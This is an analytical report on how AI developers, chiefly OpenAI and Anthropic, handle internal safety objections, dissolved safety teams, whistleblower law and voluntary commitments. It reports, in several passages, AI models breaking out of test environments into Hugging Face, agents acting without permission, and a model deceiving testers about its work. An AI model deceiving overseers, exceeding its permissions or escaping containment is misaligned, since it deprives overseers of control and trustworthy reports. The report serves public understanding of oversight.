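OpenAI created its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves, and pledged a fifth of its computing power to the effort. The team's two leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. They resigned within days of each other in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He added that his team had been "struggling for compute" (Lawfare).

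OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as its leaders left and gave the work to other researchers. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, responded that they were willing to delay a release that didn't meet their safety standard. More people left over the summer. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight others who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left, estimated that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left (Nolan, 2025).

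Lawfare concluded that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. Leike's complaint about computing power supports that view, because it was specific and OpenAI could have used its records to refute it if it were false. But Sutskever had helped dismiss Altman six months earlier and might have found it hard to stay regardless of the safety budget. Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI, and his estimate depends on whom he counted. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, so their expertise stayed in the industry, but OpenAI had fewer senior people who might object to later decisions.

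### Four teams in about two years

OpenAI has broken up at least three safety teams since 2024, and the Financial Times reported a fourth.

| Team | When OpenAI broke it up | Known objection beforehand | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Its leaders disputed the company's priorities and wanted more computing power | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Its head had told executives and the board about gaps in the company's preparations | Other teams |
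| Mission Alignment | February 2026 | None known | Research and product teams |
| Preparedness | July 2026, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it | None known | Senior staff in existing teams |

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that could match people at most work. OpenAI dissolved the team when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned. His colleague Rosie Campbell left soon afterwards, writing that some of the past year's changes had "unsettled" her, according to Futurism.

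OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months (Intelligibberish, *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us*, 2026). Nobody has published evidence that its six members had quarrelled with the leadership. Nor has anyone published evidence of such a quarrel involving OpenAI's head of safety, whose planned departure Chen (2026) reported on 11 July in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Even if no past objection caused OpenAI's decision to put research and safety under one executive, the decision matters for future objections, because the person who hears a complaint about a model may also be responsible for the research it would delay.

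OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed the Financial Times report that OpenAI had shut the team down at the end of July to streamline the company before selling shares to the public. A spokesperson answered, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but also described separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. The dispute is therefore partly about wording, since both sides agree that different people now handle different subjects.

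Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks. Suppose one leader finds that a model is slightly too willing to steal passwords, and another that it knows slightly too much about pathogens. Each might accept the risk in their own field, but a model that could break into a laboratory and understand what it found there would be more dangerous than either result suggests. Jain could still put the two findings together if both reached her in time.

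In 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a cycle that had already happened at Meta, Google and Twitter. The company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, loses interest when the safeguards cost money, and finally breaks up the team while announcing that safety is now everyone's job. Superalignment fits this cycle well. Mission Alignment and Preparedness fit only the ending, since there is no public record of an earlier argument. Counting all four as punished dissent would overstate the evidence, though a company that keeps moving its safety staff makes it harder for them to build the standing they need to object effectively.

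### Warnings before the break-ins

In the best-documented case of executives dismissing an objection, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face and other outside systems in July 2026. They warned that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The two employees said OpenAI added no security measures afterwards.

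This is stronger evidence than most accounts from unnamed staff, because the reporters read the emails. A Chinese summary of the investigation, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), adds that other employees and independent researchers considered the exchange typical. Several outside researchers had found flaws that exposed staff messages, source code or ChatGPT users' conversations, and said OpenAI at first didn't take their reports seriously. Employees said Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved.

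OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts promptly when researchers report flaws. He also said that it needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its AI development. By then OpenAI had disclosed a series of incidents in which its agents acted without permission. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes six of them. Google, Meta and Anthropic had disclosed incidents too, so ignoring these two employees can't fully explain what went wrong in the industry.

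*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) called for OpenAI to replace its management. Knowing how many other warnings the executives received would help readers judge that proposal, because after an accident people remember only the warnings that came true. Executives have to disregard some warnings. If staff sent 100 serious warnings a year (an invented figure) and each one stopped testing for a week, the pauses would add up to almost two years of lost testing time annually.

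That defence is weaker here than it would be against a demand to halt a launch, because the two employees were asking for better monitoring, which a company can often add while tests continue. Better monitoring might not have prevented the break-ins, however. OpenAI's staff also misjudged a warning sign in June, when they let a suspicious test continue.

### Objections that executives accepted

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Researchers who tested it found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. This second fault is similar to the password stealing, but milder. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that Jain said the model wasn't reliable enough to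 release safely. OpenAI cancelled the launch and conceded that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

This is the clearest public example of staff changing a decision about a particular model. The researchers identified measurable faults, someone with authority accepted their findings, and the model was never released to customers. But like OpenAI's pause in training that summer, the decision followed the Hugging Face break-in, and no executive is on record as wanting to launch anyway. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between two and seven weeks after it had hoped to launch GPT-6.1, so it gave up less than a cancellation might imply. It also had a commercial reason to cancel, because a model that misreports its own work is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one.

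Employees of AI companies have also backed a broader demand. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. The signatories asked only for the means to slow down, although ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) treated the statement as a call to do so. Of the signatories, 394 were from OpenAI, nearly twice the number of full-time safety staff Parmy Olson counted there, so concern about the pace of development extended beyond the safety teams.

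OpenAI and Anthropic publicly endorsed the request. Altman had criticised a 2023 letter calling for a pause for lacking technical detail, but he now said that the world might need to control the pace of AI, according to 凤凰网科技's *上千名员工呼吁美国政府控制AI发展 OpenAI CEO奥特曼表态* (2026). In September he reportedly told staff that OpenAI might slow its frontier development and that he hoped other companies would follow (智通财经, *OpenAI将踩下AI“刹车”？*, 2026).

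The petition was easy for these companies to accept because it was addressed to the government, it required no developer to change anything that week, and Dario Amodei had signed it himself. Meta is a harder test. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, while Mark Zuckerberg argued the same day that predictions of AI doom and centralised control were more dangerous. Zhao could disagree with his chief executive in public, but that didn't change Meta's position.

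Some researchers have influence because they are very hard to replace. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), relaying Axios's reporting, describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers. It cites Brockman's decision to drop a planned $25 million in further political spending as a sign of these researchers' power. Safety testers probably have much less influence, because executives have less reason to heed a threat to quit from someone they think they can easily replace.

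### The October 2026 dismissals

The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said that an investigation had found a pattern of misconduct and that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

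A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety bodies, including the committee that can halt a release. Their three cases are quite different.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in independently. He said OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was still developing its rules while he worked on it.

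Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they act, so staff or another program can read it and may notice, for example, a plan to steal a password. That safeguard disappears if developers build models whose reasoning nobody can read. The letter says that Balesni kept his managers informed, discussed the work with directors and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

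By Wang's account, her case had nothing to do with an outside organisation. She had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove her access, but the department didn't. She then accidentally opened a sensitive email and told the executive within minutes.

All three deny leaking information for a 1 September article about a technique that could make OpenAI's newest models harder to monitor. They point out that the article undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such techniques.

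OpenAI rejected the three researchers' account the next day. It accused them of a "significant breach of trust" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026) and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Forlini that the three had committed several clear violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but didn't specify them or link the dismissals to METR.

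Both accounts could be partly true. A developer has good reasons to control its secrets, including some that protect the public, and a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to help an investigation. OpenAI's public statements are too vague for outsiders to tell whether that happened. Settling the question would require the policies in force at the time, the messages, and evidence of how OpenAI treated employees outside the safety teams who had done something similar. The Safety and Security Committee could examine all of these without publishing them.

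In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher on its Superalignment team, reportedly for leaking. He said he had shared a document with outside researchers for comment and had warned the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that it fired him over the warnings.

Even justified dismissals can frighten other staff if the company doesn't explain what it forbids. An employee working with METR would now have to guess which answers are safe to give, and the cautious choice is to say less. The independent investigation then becomes less informative, even if nobody ordered staff to withhold anything. The three researchers asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety groups, to keep its models monitorable, and to honour Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Written rules on working with outside groups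 would help the company too, since they would make a real violation much easier to prove.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, two days after news of the dismissals. Nobody has reported a connection between the two events.

Robinson thinks AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch leaves too little time for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's "culture is broken". He objects to the whole method of releasing a model, watching for trouble and improving the safeguards. In a passage quoted in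 Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Nuclear plants and airports, by contrast, have layers of redundancy so that one mistake doesn't become a disaster.

OpenAI answered that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. It could also defend its method by arguing that nobody can foresee every fault, and that small failures in weak models teach developers how to prevent large ones later. The aviation industry also learned much of what it knows from crashes. But this argument holds only if safeguards improve faster than the damage from each failure grows. In an invented example, if a company halves its number of failures but each one becomes ten times as harmful, total harm rises fivefold.

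Robinson's job gave him an unusually broad view of how OpenAI prepared its launches, but not necessarily of how other developers work. "Culture" is difficult for an outsider to measure, but the claim about redundancy is easier to test. An auditor could take one safeguard, such as the barrier between a test environment and the internet, and check what would happen if it failed. The Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's models got past that barrier, supports Robinson's claim about redundancy.

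### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

There is much less evidence from other developers. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", as Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) reported. He wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026). Neither account identifies a decision he had tried to change. Jacob Coxon's complaints when he left Anthropic in September were also about priorities in general. These resignations are evidence of unhappiness at Anthropic, but they don't show how its executives respond to a specific warning.

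At Google DeepMind, an employee reportedly proposed terms for the company's military contracts and got no answer. Without a reply, an employee has no decision to appeal, and outsiders can't tell whether executives rejected the proposal or never read it. Requiring written replies to formal safety proposals would at least make that clear. In Google's best-known earlier dispute, Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, left in 2020 after managers objected to a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

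Meta whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents in 2021 about harm from Facebook and Instagram. Her case concerned social media, not frontier models, but it shows how much documents help whistleblowers, because outsiders could read the company's own research instead of relying on her opinion of it.

Intelligibberish reported that nearly half of xAI's founding team had left by February 2026. There is little public evidence about how many left over safety. Because xAI has so few safety staff, a lack of internal objections would be almost no evidence that its models are safe.

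### What protects someone who objects

In 2024 the main obstacle to former OpenAI staff speaking out was an agreement not to criticise the company, which it asked employees to sign when they left. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox reported on the terms in May, OpenAI said it would remove the harshest ones.

The following month, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI". They asked companies not to enforce such agreements against people who raise concerns about risk, to let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish those who go public after other routes fail. Platformer was sympathetic but noted that the signatories gave few details. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage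 was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. The signatories' confidentiality agreements may explain the lack of detail, which left readers with few specific claims to check.

OpenAI also set up an anonymous hotline in 2024. It lets staff send warnings anonymously but can't force executives to act on them. The two employees who worried about monitoring in 2026 had no trouble reaching senior management.

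California's SB 53 gave some of these protections legal force in January 2026. Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents may report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, and a frontier developer may not punish them for it or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

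The limits of the law become clear when it is applied to the cases at OpenAI.

| Disclosure | Would SB 53 protect it? |
|---|---|
| The two employees' emails to executives | Possibly, if they did safety work and reasonably believed that the danger was catastrophic |
| Korbak's communications with METR | Probably not, because METR is a private organisation |
| Robinson's essay in The Atlantic | No, because the law doesn't cover disclosures to the press |

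The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An employee who sees a model steal one password must therefore decide whether the theft is early evidence of a risk on that scale, and may have to defend that judgement in court.

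Other laws fill some of the gaps. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered violations of its AI Act, and in some circumstances they protect people who go to the press. But most frontier developers' staff work in the United States, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, outside the EU. American securities law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Since November it has covered Anthropic's staff, who could use it if the company misled investors about safety. It wouldn't protect an employee who objected to a dangerous decision but thought Anthropic had described it honestly.

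### What public objections can reveal

Satisfied employees rarely write publicly about their employers. Many dissatisfied ones also keep quiet because they fear losing their jobs, shares or friends. The number of public critics is therefore a poor measure of how many people share their view.

Suppose two developers each have 400 safety staff. At the first, 40 of them think leaders ignore serious warnings, and one in ten of them says so publicly. At the second, 200 think so, but only one in fifty of them speaks out. Outsiders would hear four critics at each company, although five times as many staff at the second hold that view. These figures are invented, and the real ones aren't known for any developer.

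The public record understates how often staff succeed, because a tester who persuades a manager to fix a fault makes no news. It also leaves out people who raised a concern once, got no reply and gave up, so it understates failures too. OpenAI's prominence in the record may partly reflect its size, the attention journalists give it and its own disclosures.

Even if every other employee was content, the emails show that OpenAI's executives received a specific warning and put the schedule first. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 shows that the company can also act on its researchers' findings. These two cases don't show which response is more common.

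Estimating how often objections lead to a change would require evidence that doesn't depend on which staff choose to come forward. An outside body could anonymously survey all of a developer's safety staff, asking whether they had raised a serious concern in the past year and what came of it. An auditor could also review the reports that SB 53 requires large developers to share with their directors each quarter, and count how many led to a change.

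## Whether voluntary promises have been kept

An employee who objects to a launch has a stronger argument if the company has publicly promised what they are asking for. AI developers have made many such promises since 2023. They have mostly kept the ones that also help sell a model, such as describing what it can do. But OpenAI appears to have broken an expensive promise, and four leading developers have weakened or dropped promises to stop if they couldn't make a model safe.

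### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, Nvidia among them, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to do the following:

- test their models, with help from outsiders;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
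- protect unreleased model weights;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-made images and sound;
- report what their models can and can't do;
- research harm to society;
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that, by the end of 2024, it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

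The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them advertise the models.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9%, which can't be right because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two-thirds, so the average can't exceed 21%. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, showed that they had named a trust and safety team and given it adequate resources or authority.

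A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The companies had promised to publish information about their models, but not about how they kept most of their other commitments. They also have good reason not to publish how they protect their model weights, since the details could help thieves. Other scores are too generous, because half the companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound even though they made no models that produce either. Without the four labelling indicators, the overall average falls to about 47%.

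The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, since a company earned the same point for something it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues blame much of the uncertainty on the commitments' often vague wording and on the White House's failure to set up any way to monitor the companies. Five of the six companies that signed the Accord in 2026 had made these earlier commitments, and those five scored 71% on average.

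### The Seoul safety frameworks

The promise to publish safety frameworks is easier to check because it had a deadline. Sixteen companies made it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, as part of a set of commitments. The number of signatories later rose to 20, and the frameworks were due by a summit in France in February 2025, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*.

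In March 2025, a month after the deadline, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the testing nonprofit METR, included at least 11 companies. One of them, xAI, had published only a draft, which it didn't replace until August. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that by November, 12 signatories had a framework and eight still had none. The eight included all three Chinese signatories: MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai.

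Publishing a document takes little effort, so 12 out of 20 is a poor result. But the deadline seems to have had some effect. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced over half of the frameworks in 2025, and most of those on METR's list had appeared by March.

The signatories also made a much more demanding promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep severe risks below limits they had set in advance. Nobody can easily tell whether they have kept it. Frameworks typically don't state those limits as numbers, whereas the nuclear and aviation industries do, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Stelling and colleagues found the commitments in all 12 frameworks too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. If a company promises "appropriate" protection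 once a model becomes "significantly" better at hacking, it can release the imaginary password-stealing model and truthfully say it followed its framework.

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024, a year after adopting its framework. It found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. Few companies publish a list of their lapses, but Anthropic itself decided which ones to include and how serious they were.

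### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

When OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never got close to that amount and that executives repeatedly refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Tech Brew, citing a 2026 New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

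One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. A share of 1–2% falls well short of the first two readings. Under the third, OpenAI could have said until 2027 that it would still provide the chips, but it dissolved the team after ten months.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's capacity then grew, hypothetically, tenfold, a fifth of the original amount would be 2% of the new total.

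Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after the attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, while another said the team had struggled from the start. But they agreed on the main point, which also fits Jan Leike's complaint when he resigned. These accounts are the strongest public evidence that a frontier developer broke a specific promise about safety.

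### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known promise is better described as withdrawn than broken. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures couldn't keep up. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement Anthropic wrote for the British government, described this commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

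From the beginning, the promise had an exception, but only for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any competitor that posed a serious risk to the world because it was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic put the wider exception in a footnote, and GovAI, a research organisation that compared the old and new policies, thinks Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was.

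On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy. Anthropic now recommends strong safeguards for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | May 2025 version | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| If Anthropic can't protect a model well enough | Withdraw the model or delete its weights if temporary measures fail, and pause training of similar or stronger models | Publish a report on the risks and explain whether the benefits justify them |
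| When Anthropic promises to delay | Whenever the required safeguards aren't ready | For highly capable models, if it is clearly ahead of all competitors or if they all have strong safeguards |
| Protecting weights from government hackers | Required for a model that could dramatically speed up AI development | Recommended for the whole industry |

The new promise to delay doesn't apply in a close race against a careless rival, when a company is most tempted to skimp on safety.

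Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. If it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The capability levels in the old policy had proved hard to measure, so Anthropic couldn't use them to convince governments and rivals that a danger had arrived. The US government had moved slowly on safety. No single company could provide some of the protections that later models might need. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable government hackers is "currently not possible".

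Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some decided no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. GovAI's reviewers were also dismayed at first but came to accept the new policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also valued the addition of regular risk reports, which cover some unreleased models, and a public list of safety goals. They still worried that Anthropic would mostly be assessing its own work, and that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the reports. They argued that if regulation is the only solution to the race, Anthropic should push harder for it.

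Anthropic's argument about competition is sound, but OpenAI and Google were already ahead of it or close behind when it made the promise in 2023. A commitment made in advance is meant to bind a company when keeping it becomes difficult.

The timing of two changes also supports the critics' case. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model could, the old policy required Anthropic to make a written case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped that requirement. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders in the same month it first put the standard into effect.

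Neither change shows that Anthropic was about to be forced to pause. It already had the security that the researcher threshold required, and it had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model. But outsiders can't rely on a promise that a company can rewrite just before it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's delay of pretraining in November 2026 is evidence of good intentions, but nobody could have counted on it in advance, because the company's policy allowed a pause without clearly requiring one.

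### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that its own decision wouldn't meaningfully add to the risk. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, included pausing development or deployment if safeguards weren't ready. In the February 2025 version, the company said its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. Meta promised in February 2025 to stop developing any model whose risk it judged critical and couldn't reduce. It has since published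 a more detailed framework, but the institute counts Meta among the companies that have retreated.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made these changes after Anthropic widened its footnote in October 2024 but before it dropped its promise in 2026, so they can't have been following the later decision. Once one company's framework allows an exception for careless competitors, every other company can cite that company to justify an exception of its own.

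In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. All three set the condition that rivals in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. The institute notes that none of the proposals defines what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A company could keep such a promise without ever slowing or pausing development.

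### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The institute's index, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on their safety practices as well as their promises. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance.

| Company | Grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
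| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, set the grades. Each graded the areas that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The experts were supposed to judge companies against a fixed standard instead of against one another. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades. No company scored above D+ for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

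The letter grades exaggerate some small differences. OpenAI has fallen from a C+ to a C since the previous edition, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. xAI was 0.05 points short of a D-. One reviewer could easily make that much difference.

The institute also campaigns on AI policy. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement, so a developer could lose credit for disagreeing with the institute's policy. Some of the reviewers also campaign for stronger rules. The campaigning is more likely to have lowered every company's grade than to have changed their order. Wang and colleagues used a different method and also put OpenAI, Anthropic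 and Google in the top three.

The order at the bottom is less reliable. All three companies with failing grades, as well as Alibaba Cloud, ignored the survey, which asked 35 questions about matters such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Answering it was itself one of the indicators. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them, and that it can't verify what companies report. A failing grade is still useful to customers, because a company that won't describe its precautions gives them no reason to trust those precautions. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework and still hadn't done so two years later.

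### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other industries have tried to police themselves for long enough that the results can be measured. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety.

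*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, uses federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies. Members tended to pollute more to begin with, and they then reduced their pollution more slowly than companies that hadn't joined. The trade association that ran the programme had expelled nobody for breaking its codes, so a careless company could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and leave the expensive improvements to others.

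The programme did better at preventing accidents. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran, in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), estimated that it cut accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. AI developers face a similar imbalance, since visible faults hurt the developer but most of the harm from a rare catastrophe would fall on others.

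The nuclear industry built a much stronger system. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. All of them belong to it. Teams that include engineers from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. The public doesn't see the grades, but the chief executives see one another's, and a poor grade raises a plant's insurance premiums.

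In 2010 the institute's head, James Ellis, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and now had none. Workers' exposure to radiation had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level. These improvements are large, but they are weaker evidence than King and Lenox's comparison because every company joined, so nobody knows how reactors would have performed without the institute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident.

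The institute's influence also depended on that agency. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent a scathing assessment to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Yet both bodies missed a serious fault for years at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

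| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear operators | AI developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless members pay a price | No | Yes, through insurance and pressure from other executives | Not under the Accord |
| Outsiders inspect members | Rarely | Yes, about every two years | Each company has promised to hire an auditor |
| A regulator can shut a member down | Only for breaking environmental law | Yes | The EU can order a model's withdrawal, and the US has used export controls |
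| Reliable figures show whether safety is improving | Yes, for pollution | Yes | No |
| Members compete closely | Yes | Hardly at all | Yes |

AI developers today look more like the chemical companies than the nuclear operators, and their promises are even harder to check. King and Lenox could show that the chemical programme had failed because federal law required plants to report their emissions. There are no equivalent figures for AI developers. If one company discloses ten break-ins by its models and another discloses two, the first company's models may be more dangerous, or the company may just be more honest about what they did.

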